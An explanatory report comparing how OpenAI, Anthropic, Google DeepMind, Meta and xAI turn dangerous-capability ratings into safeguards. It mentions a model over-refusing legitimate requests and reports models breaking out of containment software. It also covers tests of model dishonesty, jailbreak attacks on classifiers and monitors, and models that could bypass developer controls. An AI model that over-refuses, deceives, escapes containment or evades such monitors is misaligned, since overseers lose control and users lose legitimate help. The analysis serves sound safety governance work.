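The evidence for that rating was weak. OpenAI compared articles and chatbots produced with GPT-4o against articles by professional writers, measuring how much each changed people's opinions on political topics. The AI material was no more persuasive overall, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. That result put GPT-4o's text marginally into Medium under the thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance.

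The rating for GPT-4o's voice stayed at Low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, the model's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans, and conversations with it shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person.

GPT-4o's results in the other domains were far from concerning. OpenAI gave it 172 hacking exercises, with ten attempts at each. It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of tasks related to copying itself and acquiring resources, although it completed some of the steps.

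GPT-4o would have scored Low overall instead of Medium if OpenAI had not been tracking persuasion. The overall score alone could have led readers to think the model was moderately dangerous in general, but the card listed all four ratings. The overall score also had little practical effect, because the framework allowed OpenAI to release a Medium model without lowering its score first.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

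An AI Safety Level, or ASL, is a numbered set of safeguards. In Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, the term also referred to models, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). One number could therefore describe both a model and its safeguards. Anthropic also treated an early form of autonomy, the ability to replicate and adapt without help, as a reason to raise safeguards, so more than one kind of danger could move a model up a level.

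Anthropic (2024) loosened this connection in October 2024. From then on, an ASL meant only a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which set a model needed. Anthropic also divided the safeguards into two standards. The deployment standard covers safe use by customers and employees, for example through refusal training and misuse detection. The security standard covers protecting the model, especially its weights, from theft. A capability threshold could require a higher level of one standard without the other. Anthropic said the change would let it target safeguards at specific abilities instead of broad classes of model.

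In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company divided its thresholds for weapons and AI research into two steps each. These were the rules when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025:

| Capability threshold | Ability | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain and use CBRN weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 |
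| CBRN-4 | Substantially improves the weapons work of a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 expected | ASL-4 expected |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | No ASL specified; Anthropic must argue that it has dealt with the risks of misalignment | ASL-3 |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speeds up the growth of AI capability | No ASL specified; a similar argument expected | At least ASL-4 |

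All models had to meet ASL-2, the baseline. Cybersecurity had no capability threshold, but Anthropic promised to keep assessing models' abilities in that area and to decide later what level would call for more protection.

For security, this system still followed the highest-rating rule. A model that reached both CBRN-3 and AI R&D-5 would have needed at least ASL-4 security, the stricter of the two requirements. The deployment standard was narrower. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards could withstand persistent attempts to misuse "the capability in question", so a weapons rating did not require equally strong filters on hacking or any other subject.

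The level numbers became confusing as the system grew more detailed. Anthropic's testers described the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work as "ASL-4 autonomy", although it required only ASL-3 security. By March 2025, Anthropic had acknowledged that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It had committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it built a model at the level below. It replaced that commitment with a promise to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it raised its safeguards.

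### Why Claude Opus 4 came under ASL-3

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under ASL-3. Anthropic chose that level because of CBRN weapons, and in practice the decision depended on biology. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on the British and American government institutes for that analysis. The US National Nuclear Security Administration did the nuclear and radiological testing, and Anthropic did not publish those results.

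Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the internet-only group, 63% for the group using Claude Opus 4, and 42% for the group using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time. Anthropic calculated uplift by dividing each Claude group's score by the internet-only group's score, which gave 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

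Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. That caution was reasonable given the size of the trial. The internet group's average score of 25% had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, and an average of 22% would have put the uplift above 2.8.

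The other biology tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out ASL-3; above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average, 22.1% | Above, as was the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Knowledge of biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 questions | 17 |
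| Four sets of general laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Reached on three |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' checks | A workable design that evades several checks | Not reached |

Deloitte's biosecurity specialists also questioned the models over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of acquiring a weapon, but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tested before.

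Anthropic used judgment in applying its thresholds. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, in the range where the policy called for more evidence, yet Anthropic kept it at ASL-2. Opus 4 passed the upper threshold on one of those tasks but fell short on several other tests. The difference in treatment reflects the overall pattern of results, in which Opus 4 was clearly ahead of Sonnet 4 on the tests that most closely resembled planning an attack.

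Anthropic also gathered scores cautiously. It tested several versions of each model from different points in training, and some were better at biology while others were better at hacking or autonomous work. The internal report to the company's leaders included all the scores that any version had achieved. Anthropic was therefore taking the maximum across versions of a model as well as across domains, and the combined profile could make a model look more capable than any single version.

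Results in the other domains would not have led to ASL-3. Four Anthropic researchers tried Opus 4 on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior colleague. It solved an average of 16.6 of 42 difficult programming problems, short of the majority Anthropic was looking for. In cybersecurity, it solved 22 of 39 public hacking challenges, and it became the first Claude model to complete a network attack exercise without special assistance. Anthropic judged that neither Opus 4 nor Sonnet 4 had hacking abilities that posed a catastrophic risk.

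### A precautionary decision

Anthropic never established that Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3. Under its policy, the company had to act as if a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had also decided to prepare stronger protections for its next most advanced model, whether or not they proved necessary. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to improve them through use. The company said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

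Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questions whether Anthropic's tests support its decision. Anthropic considered a written plan a much weaker measure than a real attempt, which also depends on materials, persistence and hands-on skill. A later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives a reason to take that limitation seriously, because AI models made no significant difference to novices' success. The tests are poor evidence that Opus 4 would have enabled an attack, but better evidence that Anthropic could not rule it out.

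Anthropic's new deployment safeguards covered only part of the CBRN domain. The main safeguard was a set of classifiers that checked users' requests and the model's answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of harmful material. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, although Anthropic was considering extending them to some other CBRN threats. Anthropic also offered rewards for finding ways around the classifiers, and it could exempt vetted organisations from some of the blocking. When Anthropic repeated the biology requests from its general safety tests with the new safeguards on, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

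The security measures applied to the whole model. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls, including a rule that an employee needs a second person's approval to access the weights. It also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the company would have a better chance of noticing. Anthropic designed ASL-3 security to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies, but not employees with access to the systems that process the weights, or state programmes that specifically target the company.

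### Arguments for a single level

The best reason to use the highest rating is that anyone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities. For example, concern about biological risks led Anthropic to strengthen protection of Claude Opus 4's weights, and the same measures protected the model's hacking skills, for which the company had no threshold. Customers could use the model as before, and the measures mostly inconvenienced Anthropic's own staff.

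However, the risk of theft is a reason to set a single level for security but not for deployment. On its own service, Anthropic could limit the new classifiers to biological weapons.

A single level is also easy to check. Anyone who reads the GPT-4o card can see that its overall score follows from the four ratings, and a company using this rule cannot quietly decide that three good results make up for a bad one. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the ratings are right. For GPT-4o, they would have had to judge whether three wins in twelve comparisons justified a Medium rating. They also learn little from the level about the actual protections. Someone told that Opus 4 was under ASL-3 might have assumed that its new classifiers blocked chemical weapons requests, but initially they did not.

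### Arguments against it

An overall level doesn't show which domain produced it. With GPT-4o, this was a minor problem because OpenAI also published the individual ratings. It would matter more if a company published only the overall level, or if customers and regulators read no further. An employer worried about hacking and a health agency worried about viruses would both learn that a model was rated High, but not whether the rating came from the risk they were worried about.

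Because one high rating is enough, the rule also increases the chance of a false alarm. Suppose each of four domains has a 10% chance of wrongly receiving a High rating, and the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false High is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A borderline result in persuasion was enough to raise GPT-4o's overall score to Medium. That didn't delay the release, but a borderline result between Medium and High would have delayed it until OpenAI had reduced the risk.

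The most common objection to a single level is that it over-protects domains with low ratings. This would have been a serious problem for Opus 4 if Anthropic had responded to the biology results by restricting everything from software testing to machine learning research. Anthropic avoided the problem by keeping the classifiers narrow, which worked because it had already stopped treating an ASL as one package of protections for the whole model.

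The rule can also leave a domain under-protected. If a model is already at ASL-3 because of its biology capabilities, reaching a threshold with the same requirements in a second domain does not change its level. A reader who follows only the level would miss the new danger, and the existing safeguards might not address it. In Anthropic's case, hacking was the most obvious gap. The policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so even a large improvement in hacking ability would not have raised the ASL automatically, and the classifiers designed for biological weapons would not have stopped a cyberattack.

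## Separate ratings and safeguards for each domain

OpenAI and Google DeepMind choose safeguards domain by domain. Each rating calls for its own protections, and the model receives all of them together. If r(d) is a model's rating in domain d, and S(d, r) is the set of safeguards that rating r requires in that domain, the model's full set is the union of the sets for all the domains:

S = S(1, r(1)) ∪ S(2, r(2)) ∪ S(3, r(3)) ∪ …

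If two domains require the same safeguard, such as strong security for the model weights, the developer applies it once. Setting safeguards separately for each domain, unlike setting a single level for all of them, works even if ratings in different domains are not comparable.

The table applies both rules to Models A and B from the earlier example.

| Situation | One level for the whole model | Separate safeguards for each domain |
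|---|---|---|
| Model A is High only in cybersecurity | All High safeguards | High safeguards for cybersecurity |
| Model B is High in every domain | All High safeguards | High safeguards for every domain |
| Model A later becomes High in biology too | No change | High safeguards for biology added |

### OpenAI's 2025 framework

OpenAI has used separate safeguards since the second version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. The company dropped the Low and Medium ratings because they had played no practical part in its work, and kept High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical capability creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

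| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat by itself |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
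| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed |

A High rating brings different obligations in each domain:

| Domain | Security | Protection against misuse | Protection against misalignment |
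|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High standard | Before public release | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | High standard | Before public release | Before large-scale use inside OpenAI |
| AI self-improvement | High standard | Not listed | Not listed |

The differences reflect where OpenAI expects the harm to arise. A novice seeking help with a pathogen would normally use a public product, so the biology safeguards must be ready when the product is released. A model that is good at hacking could break through the company's own controls before any customer has access to it, so the cybersecurity obligations also cover internal use. For AI self-improvement, the company worries that research will outpace its safety work. Blocking customers' requests would do little to prevent that, and OpenAI treats the High threshold mainly as a deadline for making progress on safety research and security.

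OpenAI staff decide how to measure each protection and how well it must perform. For misuse, OpenAI accepts arguments that users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitoring would stop them before the harm became unacceptable, or that the people with access can be trusted. One of these arguments may be enough for a given route to harm.

This replaced the 2023 practice of repeating the capability tests on a model with its safeguards switched on, which OpenAI now calls flawed. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, explained the problem. Safeguards usually work when someone asks a dangerous question directly, so the protected model scores low. But a determined attacker would use a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around the safeguards, and the low score is little evidence of whether a jailbreak would work.

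### What a Critical rating requires

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development if a model is rated Critical in any of the three domains, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not written that standard, but it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity before OpenAI published an update to its framework. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating, the company promised to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the new version would bring together the safeguards for training and deployment. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns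 from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A significant number of Astra workloads had also stopped, but some training and testing continued in environments that met the new security requirements.

OpenAI does not appear to have published the revision by early December 2026. In late September, it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives early guidelines for the evidence a company should have before continuing a training run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges the company's protections by stage, from research through internal use to public release. But OpenAI still grouped the test results for GPT-6.2 by the three domains of the 2025 framework. In May, OpenAI published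 a separate governance framework that explains how its practices fit Californian and European law, but it did not intend this to replace the 2025 framework.

OpenAI arguably followed its own rule if safeguards designed for one model count as specifying a standard. The company made the formal Critical finding on 1 September, after several weeks of strengthening its protections, and described Astra's safeguards in the system card two days later. It did not stop all work on Astra before the formal finding, though until then it had found only that a Critical rating was possible.

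OpenAI has not published a general standard that the next Critical model would have to meet. Outsiders can compare the safeguards for a model rated High with the examples in the framework's appendix, but for one rated Critical they have little to use as a comparison except what OpenAI did for Astra.

### Ratings in the GPT-6 family

On 22 September 2026, OpenAI added two smaller models to the family. GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper alternative to Astra, and GPT-6 Luna is the fastest and cheapest of the three. In November, the company released GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol. The GPT-6.2 ratings below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

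| Model | Cybersecurity | Biological and chemical | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6 Luna | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |

If OpenAI still gave each model a single overall rating based on its highest domain rating, it would rate both GPT-6.2 models Critical, and the ratings would not show that the models differ in AI self-improvement. GPT-6 Astra would also be Critical overall, although its biology results are similar to GPT-6 Sol's.

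The next table gives the three GPT-6 models' scores on tests of hacking and biology. Astra's biology scores are the raw ones, which do not count refusals as successes. OpenAI gives only one score each for Sol and Luna on each test and does not mention an adjustment for refusals.

| Test | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
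| The same kind of task with flaws from June to August 2026 | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-Bench Pro: finding flaws in two JavaScript engines | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: breaking through containment software | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Virology troubleshooting (High: 31%) | 55.8% | 50.6% | 49.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended (High: 54%) | 41.4% | 44.4% | 34.9% |
| Tacit knowledge (High: 80%) | 63.3% | 79.2% | 69.2% |
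| TroubleshootingBench (High: 36.4%) | 48.4% | 45.3% | 38.6% |

Sol is far behind Astra at hacking but close to it in biology. On two of the four tests for Critical in biology, Sol scored slightly higher, with 0.534 to Astra's 0.528 on viral packaging and 0.463 to 0.45 on cell entry. Both of Sol's scores were still below the thresholds. In line with these results, the two models have the same rating in biology and differ only in cybersecurity.

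### Why Sol and Luna share a rating

Sol scores almost twice as high as Luna on ExploitBench, but OpenAI treats both as High in cybersecurity. A rating covers the whole range of capability between two thresholds, however wide. Sol would have to come much closer to Astra's abilities to be rated Critical, and OpenAI would rate Luna lower only if it were satisfied that Luna is below High.

The ExploitBench scores also overstate the difference between what the two models can do. OpenAI gives each model five attempts at each flaw and divides the path to a working attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. A model earns partial credit for the steps it completes, so Luna's score of 43.4% does not mean it produced working attacks on 43.4% of the flaws.

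Sol and Luna both do much worse on tests that give no credit for partial progress. ExploitGym has 869 challenges, and a model passes one only if it turns a known flaw into a working attack. Sol passed 22.1% and Luna 11.6%. With the flaws from summer 2026, Sol rarely succeeded and Luna never did. Sol is clearly better at hacking than Luna, but neither comes near Astra on the tasks most relevant to the Critical threshold.

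It is harder to tell whether Luna is above the High threshold and, if so, by how much. OpenAI has retired its old tests for High, and its card for the GPT-6 family gives no score at which a model becomes High in cybersecurity. OpenAI says it is "treating" Sol and Luna as High, wording that fits a precaution better than a proven ability.

Wide bands can put stricter limits on a weak model than its abilities justify. If Luna could not automate a serious attack, blocking some security work would inconvenience its users for little benefit. More ratings would reduce this problem, but OpenAI would have to set more thresholds, which it already finds difficult.

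### Safeguards passed on from earlier models

OpenAI kept the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna when it released new versions of both models in its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, and again in September for their GPT-6 successors, also named Sol and Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* rates all three models in the GPT-5.6 family High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It describes the safeguards as "adapted to each model's capability profile", so the protections for Sol and Luna may differ in detail.

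Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI applies its full process to a release if the model might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report covers. The company expects most releases to need few new safeguards. A small model with the same ratings as its predecessor can therefore reuse safeguards that staff have already built and tested.

The case for reusing GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for GPT-6 Sol is strong, because OpenAI found no clear overall improvement in hacking ability. The older model did at least as well on several tests. Its maximum score was higher on SEC-Bench Pro (79.1% compared with 66.3%) and ExploitGym (30.3% compared with 22.1%), although it produced more text to reach those scores. If the safeguards were adequate for GPT-5.6 Sol, they should not have to withstand much greater hacking ability in GPT-6 Sol.

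OpenAI also reused a test result. It did not run the Critical biology tests on GPT-6 Luna, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not Critical, on all four tests for High. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it assumes that laboratory troubleshooting and biological design improve together, which is not always true. GPT-6 Sol scored lower than Astra on virology troubleshooting but higher on predicting which viruses enter which cells.

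Some safeguards cannot be copied to a new model. Refusals come from the model's own training. For each model, OpenAI also has to train separate activation classifiers, which look for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. Two models with the same types of safeguards can therefore differ in how well they resist attack.

OpenAI's jailbreak tests show how large the difference can be. The company collected prompts that automated attackers had written to trick earlier models, then tried them on the new models without their usual protective monitors. For the most severe biology requests, Astra resisted 98.2% of the attacks, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. For hacking requests, Luna did better than Sol, resisting 87.5% compared with 79.8%.

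All three did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which resisted 10.3% of the severe biology attacks. The comparison is unfair to the older model, though, because the attackers designed the prompts to defeat models of its generation. OpenAI suspects that some of Luna's higher scores come from a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. Luna leaves more for the monitors to catch than Astra does, although both models have the same biology rating.

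### Which rating calls for which of Astra's safeguards

Astra's protections against misuse are based on its ratings in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Many share a design that OpenAI adapts to each domain, particularly for dual-use work, which can serve legitimate or harmful purposes.

| Protection | Common to both domains | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Training against jailbreaks | Covers work that could contribute to biological weapons | Adds simulated tasks in which the model has to act safely as well as answer safely |
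| Stricter refusals in risky situations | A setting OpenAI can switch on | Covers more dual-use biology | Covers most dual-use security work |
| Monitors | Fast classifiers, then a reasoning model that can block a response | Restrict help such as troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment | Restrict help such as large-scale automated searches for flaws |
| Action against accounts | Closer review, restrictions and bans | Looks for repeated attempts to get usable weapons help | Looks for repeated attempts to build multi-step attacks |
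| Trusted access | None; the programmes are separate | For life-science organisations | For security professionals and organisations |
| Security for the weights | Access controls, monitoring and protection against theft | Required at the High standard | Strengthened for a possible Critical model |

The monitors share a common design but still need separate rules for each domain. In biology, OpenAI worries less about a single harmful answer getting past one layer of protection. It believes an attacker would need repeated, tailored help at several stages, so refusals, blocks and bans can add up to a serious obstacle. OpenAI tests its biology safeguards against three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker.

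A user can split a cyberattack into steps that each look harmless and spread them across several conversations or accounts, so OpenAI assesses whole operations and campaigns. Its scenarios are a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into international financial systems that causes billions of dollars in losses. For each, it considers whether Astra reduces the skill, time or money an attacker would need.

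Because of the Critical rating, OpenAI strengthened its cybersecurity protections at every layer. For accounts it considers risky, Astra refuses most dual-use security work, and the monitors use more of the surrounding context. OpenAI also revised its trusted-access programme for security professionals and added a monitor for harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. The protections that GPT-6 Sol and Luna inherited from the GPT-5.6 models predate that monitor.

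OpenAI also improved the biology protections, even though Astra has the same biology rating as GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of the model alone, its safety score rose from 0.943 to 0.998 on the most severe biology requests and from 0.911 to 0.970 on dual-use requests. A rating therefore sets a minimum level of safeguards, which can improve without a change in the rating.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

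Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). They describe abilities that could lead to severe harm without added protections, and each level has its own response.

Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below each CCL to give its staff time to prepare. In its 2025 technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity without reaching the CCL. The company thought a later version might reach the CCL within months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on protections.

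OpenAI's indicative thresholds come later, when a model may already have a High or Critical ability. Before then, OpenAI bases its work on safeguards on a forecast, not a separate score. An alert is useful only if the gap between it and the CCL is larger than the improvement from one model to the next. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol on Sandbox Bench suggests how quickly a new model could cross such a gap.

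Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and defined its thresholds by outcomes. If a model would significantly help someone work towards a catastrophic outcome but not enable them to achieve it, Meta would rate the risk high and keep the model inside the company until it had reduced the risk to moderate. If the model would uniquely enable the outcome, Meta would rate the risk critical and stop development. Meta's rule for high-risk models was closer to OpenAI's 2023 rule than to its 2025 one, because Meta had to lower the rating before release, whereas OpenAI can now release a High model with suitable safeguards.

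xAI, the developer of the Grok models, set some of its limits on behaviour instead of ability. Under its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, a model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests, for instance about biological weapons. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI used MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. The model had to be dishonest in less than half of the cases.

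Limits of this kind are easy to check, and they apply to the model people will use. But a model can pass them while having very dangerous abilities, so they offer little protection if someone steals its weights. The limit on dishonesty is also loose, since a model that lied in 49% of the cases would pass. Google DeepMind gives behaviour a smaller role, where it can justify an exception at the lowest misalignment threshold.

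### Are the thresholds and safeguards too vague?

Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI's 2025 framework connected tests and protections more sensibly than the 2023 version, but that it was too vague to be much of a commitment. The High threshold in biology does not specify how many novices a model has to help, so it could mean one in 10,000 or all of them. In cybersecurity, the High threshold refers to automating attacks, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that a model could make human hackers much more dangerous before it automated anything.

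The required safeguards are equally open to interpretation. OpenAI requires safeguards for High capability to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard that could apply at any level of danger. The framework lists many possible protections and ways of testing them, but doesn't specify how strong the evidence has to be. It relies on broad security principles, such as limiting each employee's access. Stein-Perlman wanted OpenAI to name the attackers it expected to withstand and publish the results of attempts to break in.

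OpenAI's later practices address some of this. It has not defined what share of novices would count, but its indicative thresholds tie the biology rating to the scores of human experts. Stein-Perlman also argued that a developer needs a safety margin in addition to a lower bound on a model's ability. Counting refusals as correct answers provides some margin in biology, as does treating a model as High before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI adopted these practices after the framework and could change them without revising it.

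The later system cards also contain much more evidence about safeguards. For Astra, OpenAI reports that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used computing equivalent to about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI chip. The search found new techniques for getting the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. Four private organisations also tried to break the safeguards, and they had more information than ordinary users about how the monitors responded. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

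OpenAI's staff are supposed to decide how well each safeguard must perform, but the public card for Astra still gives results without those minimums. For example, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused in SecureBio's test, but readers cannot tell whether 75% would have been enough for release or whether OpenAI should have required 95%. On security, OpenAI has become more specific about isolating its research systems and encrypting saved models, but it does not identify the attackers these measures are supposed to stop.

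Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a minimum for each protection would matter. SecureBio first received a version with the biology classifiers switched off, which rarely refused requests for help evading DNA suppliers' safety checks. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers were making up for the weakness in the model's training. An outsider could not tell from OpenAI's published rules whether the earlier version would have met the High standard with one layer of protection largely missing for this task.

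## Capabilities that are dangerous in combination

Rating each domain separately works well when a single ability is enough to cause the harm. But some harms require two abilities, and a model can be fairly good at both without reaching the threshold for either. For example, to carry out a long cyberattack by itself, a model has to find weaknesses in a network and keep working for hours or days with nobody to correct it.

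### A worked example

Suppose a developer scores models from 0 to 1 on hacking skill and on the ability to act unattended, with a threshold of 0.7 for each. Each score is the chance that the model manages that part of an attack. If the two parts are independent, the chance that it manages both is the product of the scores:

P(both) = P(hacking) × P(unattended)

| Model | Hacking | Acting unattended | Thresholds reached | Product |
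|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.6 | None | 0.36 |
| Model D | 0.8 | 0.1 | Hacking | 0.08 |

Model C is four and a half times as likely as Model D to complete an attack alone, but only Model D gets extra safeguards. Lowering the thresholds for hacking and for acting unattended to 0.5 would give Model C extra safeguards too. But it would also add them to a model that scored 0.5 for hacking and 0 for acting unattended, which could not complete such an attack.

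The developer could instead set a threshold for the product, such as 0.3, which would flag Model C but not Model D. But Model D would still need protection against misuse, because a human attacker could supply the persistence it lacks. A rule about combinations therefore has to supplement the separate thresholds rather than replace them.

Independence means that success at one part makes success at the other no more or less likely. That assumption is doubtful here, since a model that can detect its own mistakes will probably do better at both. Without independence, the second factor has to be the chance that the model can work unattended in the cases where its hacking succeeds. If that chance were 0.9 for Model C, the result would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, not 0.36.

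The scores still limit how likely each model is to complete both parts. Model C completes each part 60% of the time, so its chance of completing both is at most 60%. It fails at each part 40% of the time, so even if the failures never coincide, they affect only 80% of attempts, and its chance is at least 20%. By the same reasoning, Model D's chance is between 0 and 10%. Model C is therefore more dangerous as an unattended attacker however the abilities are related, but the developer could misjudge how dangerous it is by a factor of three.

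Real test scores are not probabilities of this kind, and a developer would learn more by testing the whole attack. OpenAI does some of this in cybersecurity. For its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI analysed past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack end to end, and operating consistently. It used one benchmark for each skill and would not consider a model High unless it did well on all three. This avoids false alarms about models with only one of the skills, but a model just below all three pass marks would look safer than it is.

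### Autonomy in OpenAI's framework

The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of domains. OpenAI's 2025 framework has three tracked domains and five research categories, which make 28 pairs. OpenAI gives special attention to one of them in the framework, hacking and autonomy.

OpenAI calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. If a model got past the company's controls, OpenAI might no longer be able to track any of the other risks, including those in domains where the model has a low rating.

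OpenAI scored autonomy as its own category in 2023, but in 2025 it moved long-range autonomy to its research categories because its account of the danger was not mature enough. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack. If a model has this ability and is also rated High or Critical in any tracked domain, including biology, the framework's "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards.

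OpenAI also accepts a lack of autonomy as evidence that a model's misalignment safeguards are good enough. A model's inability to work alone could therefore mean either that the safeguard requirement doesn't apply or that the model already meets it. The difference matters because meeting the requirement involves setting out the evidence in a safeguards report for the Safety Advisory Group to assess.

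### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place and had therefore broken a new California law under which large developers must follow their own published frameworks. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

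The disputed wording is in the framework's table of thresholds. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the requirements column lists safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" without mentioning autonomy. Autonomy appears in the risk column, which describes models able to bypass OpenAI's controls as a danger "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

The Midas Project read the requirement literally and took a High rating in cybersecurity as enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI answered that they are needed only when a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, which it believed this model lacked. In the system card, OpenAI called the requirement's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

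The Midas Project's reading fits the text better, because a company would normally state a condition in the requirement it applies to. But the text is ambiguous, and Stein-Perlman had noted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the year before the dispute, that the safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to know whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, along with the judgement of its experts. The system card contains evidence on both sides:

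- GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, and OpenAI wrote that its steady progress suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make new findings after tens of hours of analysis.
- It solved none of the challenges in a test by Irregular that requires a model to plan and execute an attack in several stages.
- It failed two of the hardest network scenarios, one of which involved evading active defences.

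OpenAI also used different standards of proof for the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it. If harm requires both abilities, being cautious about only one leaves much of the risk unaddressed.

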